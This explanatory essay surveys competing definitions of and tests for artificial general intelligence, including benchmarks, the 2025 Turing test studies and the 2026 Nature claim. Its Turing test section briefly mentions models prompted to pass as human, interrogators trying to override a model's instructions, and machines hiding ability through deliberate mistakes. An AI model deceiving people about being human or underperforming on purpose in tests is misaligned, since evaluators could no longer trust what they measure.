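# How artificial general intelligence would be recognised: the competing expert views

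## What AGI means and the main answers to how it would be recognised

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of cognitive tasks that people can do. Experts disagree about the exact definition and about what evidence would show that a particular machine meets it. Several companies say they aim to build AGI, and since 2023 some well-known computer scientists have argued that it already exists.

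In September 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model named GPT-6 Astra. Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." He also pointed to Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation built to measure the gap between current AI and AGI. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation called the result a major milestone but wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI." Nobody disputed the score, but informed people disagreed about what it was evidence of, a disagreement that stems from how much the meaning of "AGI" has shifted in twenty-five years.

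### Where the term came from

The ambition to build AGI is older than the term. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reports that the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* dates the term to the mid-20th century, though that date fits the ambition better than the term. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel says the earliest use he knows of is in a 1997 article by Mark Gubrud on future technology and its risks.

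Goertzel came to the phrase separately. Around 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad abilities at or above human level. Their provisional title, "Real AI", was too provocative, so Goertzel emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI lab DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel says the book came out in 2005, but IBM gives the date as 2007.

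The existing alternative was "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil used. Goertzel disliked it because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to the builders of Deep Blue, a strong chess program, and because philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines that behave as if they have minds really have them. "General intelligence" also recalled the g factor, psychologists' name for whatever makes people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Goertzel concedes that "general" is an awkward word, since every real system will be better at some problems than at others.

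Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American that the term "AGI" appealed to computer scientists who thought single-task projects such as Deep Blue had narrowed their field. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI research at the time, remembers it as a pejorative because it implied that everyone else was working on something frivolous. The group that adopted it was small and unfashionable. Goertzel told George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that in the 1990s anyone who talked of building thinking machines was considered "a nutcase".

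As companies and investors took up the term, it came to cover fewer kinds of task but to imply greater ability. Early definitions included physical work. One popular test, often credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, was whether a machine could enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Robotics lagged, and Mitchell notes that common definitions then narrowed to cognitive tasks, and later to those a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Science News describes a further narrowing, to most of the economically valuable ones. But Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who say AGI now mean superintelligence, and that others mean consciousness or a soul.

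### Three wordings

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026), an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu, dates this wording to 2018 and divides it into three conditions: wide coverage of jobs, better results than people get, and a high degree of autonomy. The definition does not require consciousness, emotion or humanlike thinking. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects to the economic yardstick, arguing that what counts as economically valuable depends on labour markets, regulation and what societies choose to reward. If she is right, a change in wages could make a machine meet the definition without any change in the machine itself.

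In Hassabis and Manyika (2026), *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind, because the brain is the only known proof that general intelligence is possible. His standard is the best human minds. One test he proposes is to train a system on nothing later than 1910 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He has also said that he would add physical skill, up to the level of elite athletes. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, suggested to him that a machine with all these abilities would be superintelligent. Hassabis disagreed because individual people have come up with new theories, and he reserves "superintelligence" for what no brain can do, such as thinking in 14 dimensions. He didn't address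 the fact that no single person has been Einstein, Picasso and an elite athlete, so a machine that met his standard would surpass every individual, though it would only equal humanity as a whole.

The loosest wording also comes from OpenAI. *Planning for AGI and beyond* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which compares intelligence instead of work. Johnson asks which humans the systems must be smarter than, at what, and with which tools and memory.

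Suppose a company builds a system that does more than half of all paid work, including accounting, drafting contracts, writing software, planning deliveries and running machinery, unsupervised and better than the people who do it today. Its abilities stop improving once its training ends. It cannot learn a new card game from an afternoon's play, and it has never proposed a scientific idea worth pursuing. This system meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter but falls well short of Hassabis's. It also fails ARC Prize's definition, the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Whether it is "generally smarter than humans" depends on how much weight one gives to the work it does and how much to the learning it lacks, which the phrase does not specify. If the system were changed so that it learned and invented as well as the most gifted people in every field,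 but never better, Hassabis would count it as AGI. OpenAI's charter would not, because it requires AGI to outperform people.

Differences like these move forecasts by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND drafted largely by language models under human direction, calls AGI a "family of related concepts". It separates when a system first has a capability from when it is deployed and when, if ever, it transforms society. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited in the report, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires firms to install the machines.

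### Breadth and level

Part of the confusion comes from treating generality and performance as one measurement. Generality is the breadth of what a system can do, and performance is how well it does it. A pocket calculator, in Musser's example, is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, were barely articulate, but people could ask them almost anything, so they were general at a low level of performance. Agüera y Arcas concludes that AGI arrived with those models. In a 2023 essay, he and Peter Norvig of Stanford University based this claim on the models' ability to do things that nobody had directly trained them to do.

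In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind turned the distinction into a grid. One axis separates narrow systems from general ones. The other has six levels: No AI, Emerging, Competent, Expert, Virtuoso and Superhuman. The researchers placed ChatGPT and Google's Gemini at "emerging AGI", meaning they equalled or slightly beat an unskilled person at a wide range of nonphysical tasks. A system can therefore be classed as general but not yet expert. The grid is less useful for placing a new system because, as Scientific American points out, the proposal does not specify which tasks to test or how many of them separate a narrow system from a general one.

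Someone who dates AGI to the first chatbots and someone who puts it a decade off may therefore agree on every fact about the machines, but the first judges by breadth and the second by level. Other disagreements concern more than breadth and level. Joscha Bach, another pioneer of the AGI community, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the whole internet. He said it would be much more compact than a human being and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason much better. His criterion concerns how a system acquires its abilities, which neither axis of the grid measures.

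### Jaggedness, benchmarks and harnesses

Today's systems also beat experts at some tasks but fail at others that people find easy, an unevenness that people in the field call jaggedness. Science News gives the example of models that answered doctoral-level science questions but miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". Hassabis similarly criticises models that solve Mathematical Olympiad problems but make mistakes in elementary mathematics after a slight rewording. He regards consistency as part of what AGI means, since a human mathematician would not fail in that way.

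Jaggedness makes an exam score a less reliable guide to a machine's other abilities than to a person's. A person who passes the bar exam probably has many skills that it didn't test, because human abilities tend to occur together. Mitchell warns that a machine with the same score may lack those skills.

Most of the evidence in these disputes nevertheless comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Benchmarks are repeatable, but they have well-known weaknesses. Test questions can leak into the training data. OpenAI's o3 model raises a related worry because it did well on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark whose development the company had funded and whose problems it had access to while building the model. Developers also often publish a single accuracy figure. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo complains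 that this hides which kinds of question a model got wrong, so a high average can conceal very uneven performance. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems reach the top of the scale.

A test score measures a model together with its harness, the software that controls its memory, tools and number of attempts during the test. ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that earlier work stays available. Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter. 吴 regards both scores as genuine, and takes the lower as closer to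 the ability of the model alone and the higher as that of a complete, specially tuned system. A claim about AGI therefore has to specify whether the candidate is the model alone or the model with its memory and tools.

### Five answers

Sudden recognition is the view that an event or demonstration would convince nearly everyone at once that AGI had arrived. James Manyika, a senior Google executive, put to Hassabis the idea that people would say they had AGI after something comparable to move 37, the improbable move that DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol.

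Unnoticed arrival means that people would deal with an AGI without realising it, or that no event would mark its arrival. According to 吴, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy expects AGI to blend smoothly into growth already under way, so that nobody could find the turning point even in hindsight.

Advocates of a human-level cognition test would compare a system with people across the range of mental abilities. Hassabis wants an exhaustive search for flaws and holes across that range. He would also want several examples of real invention, a requirement close to Manyika's spark, before he treated a system as a candidate.

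On the gradual-consensus view, AGI is recognised over years, as a growing share of experts accepts the label. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expressed a similar view in 2024, when he said that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time and that two people would probably not agree on the month or even the year it arrived.

The unworkability claim is that AGI cannot serve as a goal or be shown to have been achieved, because the concept is incoherent, no test could settle whether a system has it, or nobody can build it. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, for example, says there is no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural.

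### What it is, what would show it, and who may say so

Arguments about AGI often confuse three questions: what AGI is, what evidence would show that a system qualifies, and who has the authority to declare it. Medicine treats these questions separately for death, with a definition, a set of clinical tests, and rules about who may sign the certificate. A definition of AGI does not establish which observations would be enough, and even a good test does not give anyone the right to announce the result.

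A week after Brockman's announcement, the AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal in the field, examined it together with a similar claim by Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. The society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. M.G. Siegler reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that Brockman himself had called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". ARC Prize, by contrast, had a published definition and a measured result, but declined to conclude that AGI had been achieved.

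Most of the five views are about what evidence would show that AGI had been achieved. Under gradual consensus, however, expert agreement is itself the evidence, and somebody has to choose the experts. A critic who thinks the concept of AGI is incoherent rejects the question before weighing any evidence.

Who gets to declare that AGI has been achieved matters more because the people making the claims stand to gain from them. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he agreed with Altman's description of AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term", but that OpenAI needs to "achieve" it to keep raising money. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that nobody should turn AGI into a marketing term for commercial gain. He too has an interest, since a competitor's systems do not count as AGI under his stricter definition. The AGI Society reports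 that no empirical test for AGI has general acceptance, so neither company can point to a neutral way to decide between them.

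## The 2025 Turing test in which people took a machine for a human

AGI may lack an accepted test, but machine intelligence has had a famous one since the mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950. In 2025, two cognitive scientists reported that machines had passed it. Participants knew that one of their two conversation partners was a machine, but they usually mistook the most successful program for the human. This result seems to support the view that AGI could arrive unnoticed.

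### Turing's game

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with a game for three people. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often as before. In what is now the standard version, a machine and a person each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

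Turing proposed the game to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss. He argued that if the answer depended on how people ordinarily use the words "machine" and "think", an opinion poll could settle it, which he found absurd. The game also separates intellectual ability from physical ability. The interrogator cannot see, hear or touch the players, but can ask them about almost anything. Turing's examples include a request for a sonnet, an addition sum and a chess problem.

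Turing accepted that a machine might think very differently from a person and lose the imitation game for that reason. He called this a very strong objection, but said it need not trouble anyone if a machine could play well. Success would therefore be evidence of thinking, though a machine that failed might still be able to think.

Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it after five minutes. He presented this as a forecast, not a pass mark. Although he had refused to define thinking by a poll, he also expected that by the end of the century educated people would talk of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

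### The experiment

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, describe experiments whose first results they released in 2025. Cameron Jones did the work as a doctoral student at the University of California San Diego, where Benjamin Bergen is a professor. They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In each round, an interrogator questioned a person and a machine side by side on a split screen for up to five minutes. Messages were limited to 300 characters. The researchers delayed the machine's replies according to their length, so that speed would not give it away. They analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per conversation, so a typical interrogator sent about four messages each to the person and the machine.

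The comparison is stricter than in their earlier work because interrogators question two witnesses side by side and must reject a real person to choose the machine. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) had interrogators talk to one witness at a time, so an interrogator could call every witness human. Interrogators took GPT-4 for a human 54 per cent of the time, less often than they did real people.

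Jones and Bergen tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B with two prompts, which are the instructions a model receives before a conversation. The minimal prompt described the game, instructed the model to convince the interrogator that it was human, and included background such as recent news. The persona prompt also instructed the model to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they also tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with the minimal prompt, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

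| Machine and prompt | Students | Prolific participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5, minimal | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o, minimal | 17 | 25 | 21 |

A score near 50 per cent could mean that the machine was convincing or that the interrogators weren't trying. The test included ELIZA to help distinguish between these explanations. Interrogators identified it as a machine about three times in four, so they were evidently able to spot a weak program.

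Without the persona, GPT-4.5's score fell by half. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, a UC San Diego news release about the study, Bergen said that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out how to do so. Jones and Bergen do not think the need for a prompt invalidates the pass, because every program needs instructions of some kind, and a model with none would lose simply by admitting that it is an AI.

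Even with the minimal prompt, interrogators identified GPT-4.5 and LLaMa correctly in 64 and 62 per cent of games. Both figures are below the 70 per cent in Turing's forecast, although the students alone scored slightly above it. The Prolific participants identified ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, in only 73 per cent of games. That is within three points of what Turing expected of computers in about 2000, which suggests that his threshold is easy to reach when the interrogators are casual.

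### Why 73 per cent is an odd score

If interrogators could not tell the machine from the person, they would pick each about half the time. A score of 73 per cent means that something did distinguish the two, but interrogators mistook it for a sign that the machine was the human. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) makes this point against an earlier study by Jones and Bergen, arguing that a machine should never outperform people in such a test and that its best possible score is 50 per cent.

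Jones and Bergen acknowledge the oddity but reply that people differ too. If two real people competed as witnesses, one might win most of the games because of a more natural manner, and nobody would conclude that the winner was not human. This is reasonable, but their experiment included no games between two people, so it does not measure how lopsided such contests usually are. Turing's original question did include a comparison of this sort, between the interrogator's errors about the machine and those about the man.

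Jones and Bergen also argue that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of what people and AI systems are like. A machine can fit their idea of a person better than a real person does, especially when it has been coached. The human witnesses were not told to play an introverted 19-year-old, and Jones and Bergen suggest they might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had been.

### Longer games and other judges

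Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen ran a 15-minute version with 205 new Prolific participants. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then. With the persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games and LLaMa 56 per cent, while ELIZA fell to 17 per cent. GPT-4.5 had won 73 per cent of its five-minute games, but the drop to 59 is weak evidence about the effect of extra time because the model had changed as well. LLaMa offers a better comparison. Its win rate among Prolific participants fell from 65 to 56 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Longer games may have helped the interrogators a little, but not enough for them to identify the machine reliably.

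Jones and Bergen note, however, that in three-party tests of older language models, people identified the machine more than 90 per cent of the time. One of these tests had no time limit, but because the models were older, it is hard to know how much of the difference came from the longer questioning.

A Finnish experiment from May 2026 tested a newer model with no time limit. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to struggle, because its training data probably contain much less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. This prediction, registered in advance, failed. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 wrong and three undecided.

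The researchers asked the model for a suitable prompt instead of writing a persona themselves. Its prompt described a Finn aged 18 to 35 who types quickly on a phone, forgets details and is occasionally inconsistent. This weakens Bergen's suggestion that models cannot work out what would make them seem human, at least for newer models that get a separate chance to think about it.

The Finnish games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but judges asked only about five questions each. Each participant questioned two witnesses while also answering someone else's questions. With only 36 verdicts, judges had to be right about two times in three for the result to count as better than chance. The test also included no weak program like ELIZA to check whether judges could identify even an obvious machine. The result extends Jones and Bergen's finding to another language, but the evidence is much weaker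 than theirs.

In 23 exchanges, judges cited colloquial language as the mark of a human, and they were right twice and wrong 15 times. Judges who relied on their knowledge of how language models typically behave and what their limits are did better. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that a test result depends partly on how up to date the judges' ideas about AI are.

Conversation is also only one form of imitation. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) ran 72,191 short tests with 1,916 human judges, covering tasks such as conversation, describing pictures, associating words and detecting objects. The "narrowing gap" in the title implies that some difference between people and machines remained.

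No test with long sessions and expert interrogators seems to have been published for the models of 2025 and 2026. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) proposes running one by first identifying the people who are best at telling machines from humans, then having them question the machines. It is unclear who those people would be. According to the same paper, familiarity with language models helped judges in an earlier online test of GPT-4, but Jones and Bergen found no consistent benefit from knowing about the models or using them often. Knowledge of the topic may help more. Segersven and Henttonen mention a test among rock climbers in which a language model handled the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

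### From "nobody noticed" to general intelligence

Tom's Guide's *Has AI exceeded human levels of intelligence?* reports that some people, whom it does not name, see GPT-4.5's Turing test pass as further proof that AGI has arrived. It says most experts think this conclusion is premature because the models have only mastered imitation. A 2026 piece in the journal Nature also refers to Turing's standard in arguing that human-level AI already exists.

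The score is evidence of general intelligence only if the questioning was hard enough to expose a machine without it. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, it usually wasn't. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in half, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. The students asked more questions about logic and mathematics and were the better judges, although GPT-4.5 still fooled them most of the time. The most successful tactics were typing nonsense and trying to override the model's instructions, but few interrogators used them.

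ELIZA shows how simple a program can be and still fool people in a test like this. Joseph Weizenbaum's program looks for keywords and turns the user's own phrases into questions. It might answer a remark about feeling unhappy with "How long have you been unhappy?" Although it has no knowledge of unhappiness or anything else, people credited it with understanding, and this tendency to read a mind into simple responses is now known as the ELIZA effect.

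In Jones and Bergen's games, though, gullibility only partly explained ELIZA's wins. Many interrogators chose it as the human because the crude old chatbot did not sound like the polite modern ones they had come to expect. One thought that an AI would not be so rude.

The comparison with GPT-4o is stronger evidence against the inference. GPT-4o can write software and discuss chemistry, but with the minimal prompt it did no better than ELIZA. GPT-4.5 had the same abilities when it won 36 per cent of its games as when it won 73 per cent, and only its manner differed. Scores that change this much while ability stays the same cannot measure general intelligence. Bergen himself said that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

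Jones and Bergen dispute that the models won through mere tricks. A machine may lose for superficial reasons, they argue, but to win it has to seem more human than the real person next to it. However, it only has to do so in the qualities that the interrogator examines. If the whole conversation is about weekend plans, the machine has matched a person only at discussing that topic. Segersven and Henttonen point out that even this takes more competence than critics usually allow, since outsiders to a community find it hard to pass as members. It is still a small part of what AGI is supposed to cover.

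A philosophical objection applies however hard the questions are. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation that could fit into a test of a given length. Each time the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and sends back the next line. Its replies would be as sensible as those of the people who compiled the conversations, but the machine would only be looking them up. Block concluded that whether something is intelligent depends on how it produces its behaviour, not only on the behaviour itself.

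Nobody could build Block's machine. If an interrogator had a thousand sensible things to say at each turn, a table for 11 turns, about the number in one of Jones and Bergen's 15-minute conversations, would need 10³³ entries. An hour at the same pace would need 10¹³², and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block's argument requires the machine to be possible only in principle, and it is a good argument against defining intelligence by the test. It is much less effective against the claim that a pass is evidence of intelligence, since a real machine that passed after an hour of varied questions would have to be doing something other than looking up whole conversations.

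A milder form of the worry does apply to language models, because their training data contain a great deal of writing about love, grief and the feeling of wind on the face. Jones and Bergen suggest that this may be why questions about human experience were among the least effective. Turing anticipated the problem of stock answers and compared his game to an oral examination, which tests whether a student has understood something or merely learned it by heart. In his example, the examiner asks a witness who has written "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day" whether "a winter's day" would do as well, then objects that Christmas is a winter's day and Mr Pickwick would not mind the comparison.

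The best defence of the Turing test as a test of general intelligence is that an expert with several hours and a determination to expose the machine could examine almost any ability that shows up in text. The examiner could set new problems, return to an earlier answer, or teach both witnesses an invented card game and see which of them learned it. A machine that passed many such sessions would have given strong evidence of broad ability, physical skills aside. Jones and Bergen themselves propose longer tests, expert interrogators, rewards for correct answers and practice with feedback. But nobody seems to have run such an experiment, so this defence does not justify inferring general intelligence from conversations of five or 15 minutes.

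Even a demanding version of the test would be hard to interpret if the machine lost. Some of the most accurate verdicts in Jones and Bergen's study came from interrogators who noticed that one witness didn't know something any AI should know, and correctly took that witness for the human. A machine that was better than people at everything would have to hide this to pass. Turing expected this and said that his machine would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. The answer to the sum in his paper is wrong by 100, though he does not comment on the error. A system might show less than it can do in any test, so a poor result does not always mean a lack of ability.

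### Two ways of not noticing

The idea that people might not notice AGI conflates two claims. One is that people will mistake a machine for a person in conversation. The other is that they will know it is a machine but fail to see that it is generally intelligent.

Jones and Bergen have good evidence for the first claim, within the limits of short text conversations. Their interrogators were watching for a machine, which people often don't do in ordinary online conversations. Jones told UC San Diego that people who deal with strangers online should be much less confident that they are talking to a human. But he is speaking of language models, and neither he nor Bergen says that these are AGI. A system can pass for a person in a chat without being general, and failing to pass doesn't show that a system isn't general, since it could simply say that it is a machine.

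The Turing test cannot support the second claim because it conceals which witness is the machine, whereas anyone who opens ChatGPT knows they are using one. Showing that people were overlooking general intelligence would require separate evidence that the system had it and that its users did not think so. People also make the opposite mistake. Tom's Guide describes the case of a Google engineer who claimed in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA understood its own personhood. He knew it was a program, but most experts thought he saw more in it than was there.

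No prominent expert seems to have explicitly predicted that people will deal with an AGI without realising it. Andrej Karpathy's view that AGI will arrive without a visible turning point is about dating the change, not about how people will perceive the systems they use. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig come closest to making the prediction. If they are right that AGI arrived with the first large language models, the public has been using it for years, aware that it is a machine but mostly not calling it AGI. But many people who reject the label have noticed the same abilities and require more before calling a system AGI, so testing whether they can spot a machine would not resolve that disagreement.

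## The 2026 claim in Nature that human-level AI already exists

In February 2026, four academics at the University of California San Diego argued in Nature that current AI systems are already capable enough to count as generally intelligent. Their Comment, "Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear", came out of a year of discussion between the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen (not the Benjamin Bergen of the Turing test study) and David Danks, who works on data science, philosophy and policy. Nature invited the piece, which is opinion rather than peer-reviewed research.

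Readers immediately disagreed about the claim. In *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini wrote that it had been true for more than two years, while the next contributor wrote, "No, of course not."

### Forerunners in 2023

In 2023, Microsoft researchers led by Sébastien Bubeck published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a study of GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the study showed that GPT-4 could solve unfamiliar problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. In 2019, François Chollet, who devised the first ARC puzzles, had already made an argument that became a standard reply to such findings. He argued that benchmarks measure skill, and that developers can produce skill with enough training data without giving a system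 any general ability to reason.

In their 2023 essay, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig went further than "sparks" and declared that AGI had arrived. In September 2026, Agüera y Arcas told Musser that a program that learns only to predict the next word might turn out to be general, because predicting text well requires learning a good deal about the world as well as grammar. He calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it gives a system a way to approach every other task. The phrase echoes a computer science term for a problem whose solution would also solve every other problem in its class.

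Musser points out that people don't work this way. Brain damage can take away someone's speech but leave them able to do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean division between language and reasoning, and that they can call on other programs where they are weak. If he is right, this explains the models' breadth but not their level, meaning how well they do any particular thing. Ben Goertzel's complaint is about level: he told Musser that GPT-6 Astra works faster than he does but lacks a creative spark. The claim in Nature covers both breadth and level, so it needs more support than the argument from language.

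### The argument and its evidence

Chen and his co-authors begin with a common informal definition of general intelligence, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but think they can reason from clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

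1. People have general intelligence.
2. No person can do everything, and nobody is free of error. General intelligence therefore requires neither universal mastery nor perfection. It does not require a humanlike brain or superhuman ability either.
3. We judge that other people have it from their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads. No single test is decisive, but evidence accumulates.
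4. We should judge machines in the same way.
5. Current language models have given us more evidence of this kind than we ask of a person.
6. They therefore have general intelligence.

The authors support the fifth step with a three-tier "cascade" of evidence, which Erika Johnson describes in the university's account of the Comment. The lowest tier, the level of the Turing test, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. The authors hold that the leading language models meet the first two tiers, and that the third is an unfair requirement because hardly any people meet it.

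GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test belongs to the lowest tier. For the expert tier, a contributor to Leiter Reports cites a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Nature article also cites professional exams, working computer code and the transfer of skills between distant fields. Its claim is about frontier language models as a class.

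### Objections the authors expected

Some critics hold that intelligence needs a body. The Nature article replies that we would credit an alien with intelligence even if it spoke to us only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. It treats the demand for a body as a bias in favour of humans. Daniel Story, writing on Daily Nous, finds this puzzling, since the article itself defines general intelligence by what humans can do. His objection works only if controlling a body is a cognitive task, which most current definitions of AGI deny. Will Conner makes a better objection on the same site. He points out that Hawking did have a body, and says the worry was always whether a system can get feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it, not whether it has limbs. A coding agent that runs a program, sees it fail and fixes the bug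 gets some feedback of this sort, though from a much narrower world than a person's.

On agency, the Nature article concedes that language models don't form independent goals and that even coding agents usually wait to be given a task. It compares the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. A contributor to Leiter Reports objects that new, open-ended situations don't come with a task, so something has to decide what is worth doing. If the user decides, the contributor argues, the general intelligence belongs to the user. Another contributor replies that models already set themselves subgoals as they work, and that companies avoid giving them open-ended goals because the results would be unpredictable.

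The authors have the stronger argument here if general intelligence means ability. An assistant who never starts a project but can carry out any project on request is plainly intelligent. Such an assistant would still not meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires AGI to be "highly autonomous".

The authors answer the objection that models make errors by saying that people also have false memories and biases, and confidently assert false things. Elisa Freschi replies on Daily Nous that models make quite different mistakes from those people make. Another reader there adds that a philosophy professor could say roughly which of her own answers were shaky, and that we could check whether she was right.

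In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of a reply they published in Nature, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus describe a 2025 study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave firm answers even when the input flagged the uncertainty. Newer models may do better. Still, a system that cannot tell when it is likely to be wrong has a weakness that affects its work in every field. Pointing out that people also make mistakes doesn't address that weakness.

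The best-known objection to the claim is that language models are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training data and must therefore fail on truly new problems. The main evidence against this in the *Nature* paper is that the models do solve new problems. The statistician William Briggs answers in *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail* that this proves little, because a straight line fitted to data can also predict the result for a value that the data never included, and nobody thinks the line is intelligent. He is right that handling a new input is not enough to show intelligence. But solving an olympiad problem takes much more than reading a point off a line, so the comparison doesn't show that models solve such problems by similarly simple means.

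Several contributors to Leiter Reports say that models can interpolate, which means filling gaps between known examples, but cannot extrapolate beyond them. One replies that the distinction breaks down for data with very many dimensions, where almost any new input lies outside the known examples. The mathematical evidence from that time is mixed. Another contributor quotes researchers who produced a set of AI-assisted solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They thought that "the right expert" could easily have solved any of these problems.

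Brian Leiter, who runs the blog, gives an example from law. Judges' written opinions give legal reasons, but judges sometimes decide on grounds of policy or politics that they never write down. Models learn from the opinions, so he says they decide cases like law students instead of like judges. Another contributor asks whether this shows a lack of intelligence or only a lack of information. It looks more like a lack of information, since a clever person who had read only the opinions would probably make the same mistake.

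The Nature paper also answers the complaint that children learn from a few examples while models need vast amounts of text. It argues that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. This is true of chess, but it answers the complaint only if intelligence means finished skill. ARC Prize defines AGI by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so under its definition the difference between one year and ten is what matters.

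### Intelligence or simulation

The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, rejects the whole approach. He argues that the definition is circular if "cognitive" tasks are just those that require intelligence. He also thinks it is too broad, because a definition based on performance cannot distinguish intelligence from a good imitation, just as a miner who defines gold as a yellow metal cannot use that definition to rule out pyrite. For Feser, intelligence consists in forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another. He thinks skill in mathematics or science results from this, but that other processes could imitate the results.

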